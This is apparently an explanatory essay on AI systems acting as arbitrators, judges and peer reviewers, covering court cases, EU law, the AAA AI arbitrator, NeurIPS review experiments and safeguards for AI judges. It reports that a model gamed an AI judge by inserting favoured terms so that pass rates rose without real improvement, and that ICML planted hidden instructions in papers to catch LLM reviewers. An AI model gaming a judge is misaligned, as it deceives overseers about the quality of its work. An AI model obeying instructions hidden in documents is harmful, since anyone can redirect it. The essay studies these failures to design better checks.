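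Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains the court's reasoning that people who choose arbitration also choose who will decide their case, and can expect that person to decide it personally and give reasons. The arbitrator may not hand over the core of this work to another person or an AI system. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The court objected to how the arbitrator had reached the decision, whether or not the decision about the deadline was correct. The false sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and an award could survive if the arbitrator had checked the sources or if the false ones had played only a minor part.

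These duties help a human arbitrator pass two of the five tests of accountability. The arbitrator must give reasons that the parties can check, and a court can overturn an award if the arbitrator did not do the work.

### What does European law require?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 22 covers only individuals, so it would not help companies such as Rogers and Aliant.

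The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. If any human approval were enough to avoid the article, an organisation could employ someone to approve every decision without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it held that a credit score calculated by software is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI-written draft might itself count as an automated decision if the person who signs it relies on it heavily, but SCHUFA did not concern arbitration.

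Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, they should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts interpret facts and law, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Article 14 does not yet apply to these uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

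### How does an AI arbitrator share the work with a person?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers an "AI arbitrator" whose decisions a person must approve. It is available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to Gowling WLG, a law firm, the arbitration must have begun after 3 November 2025 and both parties must agree to use the system. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the limit to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

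The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI system summarises these submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

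The second step lets the parties correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result. But they never see the draft award, so they can't object to how the system weighed their arguments until a person has finalized the ruling. They also can't tell how much of the award that person wrote or changed.

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* quotes an official of the association as saying that a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". That makes the human the judge, but if that person nearly always approves the AI system's draft, the system is the judge in practice.

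The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions that arrive 20% to 25% sooner. These are the association's own figures, and they don't measure how often reviewers change a draft or miss a mistake. There may also be very few cases to study. A leyderecho post, *La IA como Juez y Árbitro* ("AI as judge and arbitrator"), reports that the association's chief executive said in an interview that only one case had gone through the system. The post is second-hand and undated, so the number may have grown.

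### LaPaglia v. Valve

A party who suspects that an arbitrator let an AI system decide the case may struggle to prove it. John LaPaglia brought a claim against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, saying that it had broken competition law and that he had paid higher prices for computer games as a result. A human arbitrator from the AAA ruled against him in January 2025, before the association launched its AI arbitrator.

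LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court to annul the decision. One of his three complaints was that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. He gave several reasons for thinking so:

- The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year.
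- The arbitrator had told the parties that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galapagos, and that he had used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club.
- The award stated facts that, according to LaPaglia, nobody had presented at the hearing. One was that the game platform Roblox offered "horror elements".
- A law clerk had asked ChatGPT about the paragraph on Roblox, and it answered that AI had probably written it.

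The last reason is the weakest, because a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is not reliable evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* calls the claim "iffy" partly for this reason. Valve replied that LaPaglia had no other evidence, and that another arbitrator had recently penalised LaPaglia's own lawyers in the arbitration for citing cases that AI had invented.

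The complaint about unsupported facts is stronger. If the arbitrator relied on facts from outside the record, the parties had no chance to answer them, which would be a fault even if he had written the award himself.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI. It dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The petition raised no question of federal law, so more than $75,000 had to be at stake. The arbitrator had awarded LaPaglia nothing, and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June. The case left open whether arbitrators in the United States may let AI do this work, and it shows how hard it can be to get a small claim before a judge who could answer that question.

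### Does a human signature mean a human decision?

A reviewer with little time has a strong reason to approve a draft award without reading the full record. At two minutes a page, a 2,000-page transcript takes about 67 hours to read and a 29-page award takes about one. The award will probably look complete and well organised, and a reviewer who has read nothing else has no reason to doubt it. But if reviewers read the whole record every time, AI arbitration would lose much of the saving that makes it attractive.

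In the single-adviser test by Carro and colleagues, hearing only one recommendation made people more confident but no more accurate. This is a rough guide to what happens when someone approves a draft, because there too nobody argues for the other result. A debate at least gives the reviewer a reason to look for a fault.

The comparison is limited because the participants were not experts, had no legal duty to get the answer right, and could question the adviser. The researchers also had the adviser argue for false statements as often as true ones, whereas most AI-written drafts may be correct. The test measured accuracy and confidence, not how many wrong drafts a professional would sign.

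*ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* shows that the risk is real, because looking up any one of the invented citations would have exposed the problem. A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one came to light partly because anyone can check whether a court case exists. If an AI system cited real cases but gave too little weight to the losing side's best argument, a hurried reviewer would be less likely to notice the error, and the loser would find it harder to prove.

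The AAA could measure this by planting mistakes in some of the drafts it gives reviewers and counting how many they catch. It could also publish how often reviewers change a draft's result. A low rate of changes would be hard to interpret without the planted mistakes, since it could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them.

### What does a person add?

A person who is less accurate than an AI judge can still catch many of its mistakes. Suppose an AI judge gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no disputes right, a person gets 80 right, and their mistakes are independent. If the person always made the final decision, accuracy would fall to 80%. But if both decide separately, they will disagree on about 26 cases, including eight of the AI judge's ten mistakes. A closer review of those 26 cases could correct most of the AI judge's mistakes.

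This works only if the person decides before seeing the AI judge's answer. Someone who reads the answer first and approves it almost every time will produce few disagreements, and most of the mistakes will remain.

People's mistakes may not be fully independent of an AI system's either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues chose debates in which style had influenced an AI judge, and those debates also influenced people. The AAA trained its system on past construction awards, so the system may have learned some of human arbitrators' common mistakes.

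A person can also take responsibility for a ruling. US law generally protects arbitrators from being sued over their decisions, so they rarely pay damages for a mistake. But they have to answer for the award under their own name, and parties can refuse to appoint them again. If an arbitrator signs without checking, a court may annul the award, as the Quebec court did. The parties could not hold a language model responsible in this way and could only complain about the people who built it or chose to use it.

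Finally, a person can stop the process. An AAA arbitrator can decline to issue a draft that seems wrong, and Article 14 will require a similar power for high-risk systems in the EU. A person can use this power well by noticing that something needs another look, even without knowing the right answer. The drawback is delay, since in the example above 18 of the 26 disagreements would hold up a correct ruling.

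## How does it compare with scientific peer review?

In peer review, scientists examine one another's papers before publication. It follows much the same steps as a challenge and arbitration protocol, and researchers have measured how often reviewing a paper a second time would change the decision.

A paper's authors are the claimants. The reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, are the challengers. They look for faults, and the authors answer them in a rebuttal. An editor reads both sides and decides whether to publish. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where an area chair does the editor's job. ACM FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, compares its area chairs to "acting editors for a journal".

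The area chair's written ruling is called the meta-review. CVPR, a computer vision conference, asks that it cover the reviewers' main points, the authors' rebuttal and the reasons for the recommendation. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) notes that area chairs also mediate conflicts. They therefore act as both mediator and judge.

A peer reviewer is only partly a challenger. Unlike the challenger in a debate before a judge, a reviewer gets no reward for defeating a paper and may praise it. Reviewers also score the paper, which is part of a judge's job.

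An editor's ruling also settles much less, because it decides whether one journal or conference will publish a paper, not whether the paper's claims are true. Researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) traced where 680 papers finally appeared after NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected them in 2014. Rogers and Aliant could not take their contract clause to a competing regulator.

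Acceptance isn't final either. Other scientists can criticise a published paper, or repeat the experiment and get a different result. The publisher can also retract the paper, or withdraw it from the scientific record. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, one publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023.

### Would a second committee agree?

Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014 and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). That time, the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

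| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row shows how often the committees would disagree if each accepted the same share of papers, p, but chose them at random. That rate is 2p(1 − p), and p was 0.227 in 2021. The real committees disagreed less often than this, but another committee would still have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures count as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that both decided.

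A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of a paper's merit, even when the committee is unanimous. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

Few of these disagreements seem to have been about a clear error in the paper. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a "fatal flaw". The conference rejected only four papers for this reason, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

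Much of the disagreement came from individual opinion. Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of the quality all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, the shared part accounted for about half of the variation:

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50.

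They also compared reviewers' scores with how often each paper had been cited seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Reviewers therefore seemed better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations measure a paper's influence rather than whether its claims are true.

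More consistent committees would not necessarily be more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree and still be wrong. They add that some variation can help when mistakes are unavoidable, because it stops the system from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. An AI judge that gives the same verdict on every run lacks this protection.

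### Peer review's own weaknesses

Reviewers are usually anonymous, which lets a junior researcher criticise a powerful one but also prevents authors from holding a careless or hostile reviewer publicly responsible. In 2021 NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers, but outsiders could check the reasons for a rejection only if the authors chose to release the reviews.

Reviewers are also gatekeepers, because acceptance at a leading conference can help a researcher's career. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog essay, argues that conference review has become a bureaucratic way to decide which papers may go on a CV. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that people should rely less on conference publications when assessing individual researchers. Otherwise, a noisy decision about a conference program can be treated as a judgment of someone's ability.

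Reviewers in a field may also follow the same fashions. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists resistance to unorthodox findings among peer review's known problems. If every committee dislikes the same kind of work, their shared prejudice will appear as agreement in an experiment like the one at NeurIPS.

Reviewers can miss plain errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

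### What happened when AI joined the reviewers?

Conferences have turned to AI partly because submissions are growing quickly. AAAI, a general conference on AI, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) adds that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay.

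The first large trial used AI to criticise the reviews rather than the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the reviews at ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference. An AI system checked these for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

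Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews on which the system sent private feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The writers of these reviews had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone who received feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report that later surveys and interviews with the reviewers raised concerns about fairness and accountability.

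In its 2026 review cycle, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review, without scores or recommendations, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey that received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful advice.

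Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% said the AI review had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and 46.6% said it had found something a person would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. Participants complained that the reviews were too long and judged novelty and significance poorly. Some feared that authors would write to please the AI system, or that people would lose their reviewing skills. Others objected in principle that using AI undermines trust in peer review.

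The survey was voluntary, and the people who ran the pilot also evaluated it, with computing credits donated by OpenAI. In a separate test, they inserted errors into 783 copies of published papers. The system detected 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single instruction to review the paper. An AI judge decided whether each review had identified the error.

ICML, a third machine learning conference, tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI in 2026. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to assess the work. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that were moved and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy.

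This does not show that AI leaves verdicts unchanged, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In a survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model. AI-detection software classified as human-written 48% of sampled reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35% of those by reviewers assigned to the permissive policy. Such software makes mistakes, but the gap suggests that the ban reduced AI use by only about 13 percentage points.

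To catch reviewers who used AI despite the ban, ICML also hid instructions in the papers telling any language model that read them to put two particular phrases in the review. The method flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the operation absurd and predicts that reviewers will look for hidden text next time.

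Undeclared AI use may already influence peer-review verdicts. According to 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ* ("Scandal in the AI world"), which relays a report in *Nature*, the detection company Pangram Labs scanned 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and judged 21% to be entirely AI-generated. The reviews it flagged tended to give higher scores.

### Has a conference let AI decide?

Peer review came close to arbitration between AI systems at Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, where AI systems were the main authors as well as the reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 253 papers from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Only the 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, so the AI scores eliminated the other 174 without human expert review. The organisers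 accepted 48 of the 79.

The three models gave very different scores despite having the same instructions. GPT-5 averaged 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the papers that human experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected its authors of reporting only favorable results. No expert scored the 174 eliminated papers, so the experiment can't show how many good ones the AI reviewers missed, but the organisers published all the papers and reviews, so outsiders could check.

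Bianchi and colleagues had also adjusted the models' instructions so that their scores would match human scores from ICLR 2022 and 2025. This is a reasonable way to calibrate an AI reviewer, but the reviewer may also pick up that community's fashions.

Larger conferences have been more cautious. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI calls its AI reviews "non-decisional" and shows them to reviewers only after they have submitted their own. AI systems will also summarise for senior committee members where reviewers agree and disagree. This makes the systems comparers, though a summary can still influence its reader. The *FAQ* for ECIS 2027, an information systems conference, says decision makers will not treat its AI review as "an authoritative judgment". NeurIPS has designed an experiment in which reviewers work alone or with one of two forms of AI help, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing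 what help, if any, the reviewers had.

This caution may be harder to maintain if AI reviews keep improving. King and Worthington claim that AI reviews now beat those by well-paid experts "by every measure we could construct". They also cite two other 2026 comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can help authors improve papers but argues that an accountable editor should still decide what to publish.

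### Which safeguards can an AI protocol copy?

Written reasons are the easiest part of peer review to copy. A protocol can require an AI judge to address the losing side's arguments, as CVPR asks area chairs to discuss the rebuttal. It can also require the reasons to be published with the record. People can then check whether the record supports those reasons, even if they aren't what produced the model's verdict.

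Declaring conflicts of interest is harder. NeurIPS may reject the papers of people who declare false conflicts to influence the choice of reviewers. An AI judge's operator could declare who built the judge, who pays for it and whether it shares a model family with either side, but a model can also have biases that nobody knows to declare. When Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) changed the author details on papers, AI reviews favored authors from highly ranked institutions. Removing names from the record, as conferences already do for human reviewers, would help, though the text may still reveal who wrote it.

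A protocol can also let the losing side try another arbiter. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one accepted about 15% of those the other rejected. If a rejected paper has that chance at each of three other conferences, and the chances are independent, it has a 39% chance of being accepted somewhere. If all three used the AI judge that had already rejected it, its chance would be close to zero. Human conferences are not fully independent either, since the same people may review for several of them.

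Later tests by outsiders are the hardest part of scientific peer review to reproduce in AI arbitration. Software can rerun a calculation in minutes, and a protocol can allow rulings to be reopened when new evidence appears. But some evidence takes years to arrive, like the citations that Cortes and Lawrence counted. Other tests need people with their own equipment, funding and reasons to doubt the claim. For example, different chairs repeated the 2014 NeurIPS experiment in 2021 with five times as many papers and found similar disagreement. Copies of one AI model could repeat a study far more often, but less independently.

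## How can an arbiter settle disputes without the final say on what is true?

An AI arbiter can end a dispute without having the final say on the facts, just as a journal editor can reject a paper without settling whether its claims are true. Designers can arrange this with safeguards that each remove one of the arbiter's powers, though every safeguard has drawbacks and can fail.

An invented example of a travel website shows how the safeguards work together. The website's AI system publishes 100,000 claims about hotels in a year. Guests, hotels and charities challenge 3,000 of them, usually after their own AI agents have spotted a problem. Fixed rules settle 1,800 of these disputes, such as those over whether a fire certificate is still in date. The other 1,200 go to an AI judge, which rules on 1,080 and leaves 120 for people to decide.

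One of the 1,200 disputes concerns the Harbour Hotel, which the website describes as having step-free access. A disability charity has submitted a guest's photograph of a step at the entrance. The hotel replies that staff put down a portable ramp when a guest asks.

### Who sets the remit?

If the judge could choose its own questions, it might go beyond the step and consider whether the hotel is honest or owes guests money. The website and its users can prevent this by agreeing in advance that the judge may decide only whether the page should show the claim. This makes the process less flexible, because if a photograph also showed a blocked fire exit, the judge could not rule on it and somebody would have to open another case.

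ADRP, Stone's draft procedure for disputes between trading agents, sets the arbitrators' remit before any dispute arises. Each principal signs a document that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees, and can't change it for transactions already under way. Only a principal may file a case, so arbitrators can't start one. An agent's warning lapses if its principal does nothing for 72 hours, or for 14 days in larger transactions. ADRP is a proposal, not an internet standard, and the current draft expires on 8 March 2027.

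A remit can also have gaps. *RFC: Procedure Manifests* (2026), a proposal on an Ethereum forum, would have both sides of a contract agree at signing on the AI judge, its instructions, the admissible evidence and the consequences. A commenter noticed that the first version required a judge's confidence to reach 0.7 but gave no way to combine its confidence over five runs. In the commenter's example, the scores were 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. Using the mean, 0.81, would release the payment to the seller, while using the median, 0.69, would refund the buyer, so whoever programmed the calculation would have decided the case.

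### Deciding what to do now

The judge can order the website to hide the claim until someone has checked the entrance, without finding that the claim is false. Suppose a false claim would cost a wheelchair user $800 for a ruined trip, and hiding a true one would cost the hotel $100 in bookings. If there is a 20% chance that the claim is false, the average costs are:

- **Showing it:** 0.2 × $800 = $160
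- **Hiding it:** 0.8 × $100 = $80

Hiding the claim is the better choice, even though it is probably true. If another website copied the ruling as "the Harbour Hotel is not accessible", it would present a precaution as an established fact. Recording the order separately from the finding removes the arbiter's power to establish facts just by issuing orders.

A developer who commented on the *RFC* proposal suggested recording the finding and the agreed consequence as separate entries. For example, the finding might be "unresolved" and the consequence "refund". The buyer then gets the money back, but the record contains no finding that the buyer was right.

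The agreed consequence still favors somebody, and the parties may exploit it. If the website hides the claim in every unresolved dispute, a rival hotel can attack true claims with blurry photographs. If it leaves the claim up, the Harbour Hotel has a reason to withhold clear photographs. Stone's draft has a similar problem. Its table of settings gives the buyer a refund when arbitrators miss their deadline, but its text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel, so that nobody can win by keeping the arbitrators from answering.

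Separate entries also help only if readers notice them. Many people who see that a website has removed a claim will assume the claim was false. Both designs are drafts, so there are arguments for this safeguard but no results to support it.

### When should a judge decline to rule?

A judge that must always name a winner will do so even when the evidence leaves the question open, as when the photograph might show a side door. Allowing "unresolved" as a verdict removes the judge's power to settle such questions. People then have to spend time on the unresolved disputes. At half an hour each, the website's 120 take 60 hours.

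In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built an AI adjudicator that scores each challenge and each reply. It rules for the challenger or the defender only if the gap between the scores reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it rules the exchange unresolved, and the defending agent must add the open question to its stated position.

They tested the adjudicator on debates about whether free will exists, between an agent that reasoned as an empiricist and one that reasoned as a supernaturalist. The adjudicator scored logic, ethics or both:

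| What the adjudicator scored | Challenge upheld | Reply upheld | Unresolved | Debates the empiricist won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% | 8 of 10 |
| Logic and ethics equally | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Ethics only | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% | 2 of 10 |

Giovannelli and Kent explain that both agents mostly argued about logic, which left an ethics-only adjudicator with little to decide. The share of unresolved exchanges and the usual winner therefore both depended on the adjudicator's standard. The test used one model and ten debates per setting, with no known answers, so it can't show whether the adjudicator declined to rule in the right cases. It does show why someone other than the arbiter should set the standard. If the travel website's share of unresolved disputes fell from 10% to 1% after an update, the new judge might be better, or it might just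 guess more often.

A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should decline to rule. A developer in the *RFC* discussion had used an AI judge to decide whether deliveries met a contract. When the developer ran it again on the same evidence, about 4% of its verdicts changed, all in borderline cases, and it had reported a confidence of 0.9 in some of them. These figures are one person's account. The developer suggested using how much repeated runs disagree instead, and the revised proposal treats any verdict that isn't unanimous as unresolved. Unanimous runs can still be wrong, since judges from the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

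*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that stops when agreement is too weak. Ten agents assess a claim, and up to two of them may be dishonest. If fewer than five give the same verdict, the protocol stops and records the reason. Designers can also require the top verdict to lead by a set number of votes. A verdict that leads by three would still lead by at least one without the votes of two dishonest agents, so it must be the most common verdict among the honest ones.

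In 50 tasks, the protocol reached a result 88% to 92% of the time when it required a lead of one vote, and 64% to 72% of the time when it required a lead of three. Each range includes tests where the dishonest agents read the others' answers first and tests where they did not. An earlier version failed to apply the requirement to every result, and it certified one verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected. Even in the fixed version, a certificate shows only that enough agents agreed, and the honest agents may all be wrong.

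### Hiding who is arguing

The Harbour Hotel's owner might be one of the website's largest customers. Removing names from the record keeps the judge from favoring a party because of who it is. Giovannelli and Kent's adjudicator, for example, doesn't see which worldview they gave each agent.

Identities can still be revealed when names are hidden. An agent that defends a non-physical soul reveals its worldview, and a photograph of the hotel's entrance may show its sign. Giovannelli and Kent didn't compare results with and without hidden names, so their experiment can't show how much hiding them helps. AI reviewers of scientific papers have shown the kind of bias this safeguard addresses, favoring authors from highly ranked institutions.

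Hiding names also removes useful evidence. If the hotel has made several false claims before, its next claim deserves more doubt. The website could give the judge the number of earlier false claims without the name, though a distinctive history might identify the hotel anyway.

Parties can also try to choose a favorable arbiter. Stone's draft prevents this with a random draw that neither side can predict but anyone can verify afterward. The draw can still be unfair if the pool of arbiters favors one side.

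### Separating the jobs

A judge that gathers the facts, argues both sides and then rules can leave out whatever doesn't fit its conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several failures of single AI judges over months of reviewing contracts and software. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained real passwords and silently discarded its own errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge also gave 4 for robustness to a program that used up memory until it crashed, while a human expert gave it 1.

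After four rewrites of its scoring instructions, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores 42.6% of the time, down from 46.3%. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. The gain came from a fixed order of work, which, unlike advice, the judge could not ignore.

Wahi proposes dividing the judge's work among four roles. In the Harbour Hotel dispute, they would work like this:

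1. An examiner lists the evidence without assessing it: a photograph of a step, a statement about a portable ramp and no photograph of the ramp.
2. An advocate makes the best case for the claim from that list.
3. A challenger makes the case against it. Fixed rules set the consequences of some findings, for example that a confirmed step with no permanent ramp rules out the words "step-free".
4. An adjudicator checks both arguments against the list and gives reasons before ruling.

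For 1,200 disputes, this would take at least 4,800 model calls instead of 1,200. Wahi hasn't tested it and makes no claims about its performance. If the examiner missed the photograph, the other three roles would work from an incomplete list, so the parties need a chance to correct the list. Four copies of one model might also overlook the same thing.

Wahi ran a related system in which one AI model drafted changes to another system's instructions, a second model audited the drafts, and neither could apply them. Ordinary code ran fixed checks, and the auditor couldn't overrule the code's rejections. Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the auditor had approved a change that then made results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these six by rerunning the tests, without which they would have gone through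 despite the separate roles.

The evidence comes from one author using one family of models, and the code is not public. Wahi's team adjusted a model to match human experts on 15 of the 54 software projects in the scoring test, then used it to produce the reference scores for the other 39.

### Can people check the reasons?

If the judge has to cite the photograph and the hotel's statement, it can't rely on a rumour about the hotel that neither side has seen. Software can reject a citation to an item that doesn't exist, and a person can check whether the photograph shows what the judge claims. Requiring citations excludes some good evidence that nobody put in the record and makes rulings longer.

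Reasons can look right without reflecting better judgment. In one of Wahi's systems, an AI judge checked whether explanations matched those of human experts. The model that rewrote the system's instructions found that the judge tended to pass explanations containing certain standard terms, so it added an instruction to always include them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faults in contracts.

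Xu and colleagues tested agents that voted with the honest agents but gave corrupted reasons. They set two automatic filters so that each wrongly flagged 5% of honest reasons. The filter that used a language model to compare meanings caught at most 8% of the corrupted reasons, while the one that compared wording caught 38% to 80%, depending on the attack. Comparing meanings failed because the honest explanations differed more from one another than the corrupted ones differed from the honest ones. In a pilot with eight tasks, a stricter answer format made the honest answers about 20 times more alike. The travel website could similarly require each reason to follow a fixed form that gives the item of evidence, what it shows and which rule applies.

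### Which version of the judge?

The travel website could replace its judge with a newer version that favors hotels, and nobody outside the company would know. If the website has to name the version and keep it for a set period, it can't do this, and the parties have a specific version to object to.

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports that changing the version of an AI judge can change who wins. In its test, AI judges decided 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14 cases and ChatGPT 5.5 in three. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, ruled the same way as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Ten of the 11 changes favored the company, so customers won five cases under Opus 4.8.

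One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card nobody had used since 2022. The older version treated the company's lack of evidence as a sign of fraud. The newer one ruled that the customer had to prove the case and hadn't done so. The parties could have avoided this difference by agreeing in advance who had to prove what.

The disputes had no answer key, so the test can't show which version was more accurate. All three writers hold posts at Kleros, whose human jurors decided the original cases. They propose that parties should know which version is deciding their dispute and be able to challenge it. That right is useful only if someone runs the old and new versions on the same past disputes. If 11% of rulings changed, as in this test, about 130 of the travel website's 1,200 disputes would end differently.

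Fixing the judge's version also preserves its mistakes. Under the *RFC* proposal, both sides would run the judge themselves before a dispute, which should prevent hopeless cases. But with a fixed version, a party such as the hotel could also keep rewording its evidence until the judge accepts it. Naming the model doesn't guarantee the same behavior, since a company may run the same model differently on its servers. The company may also retire the model before the contract ends, so the parties need to agree on a replacement when they sign.

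### A different judge on appeal

An appeal keeps a judge from having the final say on its own mistakes. Under Stone's draft, an appeal goes to five arbitrators from a different part of the pool, and four must agree. On a $250 booking, filing the dispute costs $25 and appealing costs another $37.50. But an appeal over a sum this small still goes to AI systems, which may share the first panel's weaknesses.

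For the Harbour Hotel, a better appeal would go to an inspector who visits the entrance. At $100 a visit, checking all 1,080 disputes the judge decided would cost $108,000, but checking 50 appeals would cost $5,000. The six bad changes in Wahi's system support checking directly, since the auditor approved them after reading them but they failed in a test run. A visit is less useful if the dispute is about the meaning of "step-free", because the inspector can measure the step but can't determine whether a ramp on request is good enough.

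### Keeping dissent and letting rulings lapse

If three judges decided the Harbour Hotel dispute by two votes to one, the website could make the decision look certain by publishing only the result. Publishing the dissenting judge's reasons as well would prevent this. If that judge had objected that no staff are on duty at night to put down the ramp, and a guest later got stuck outside, people could find the objection and check other rulings for the same weakness.

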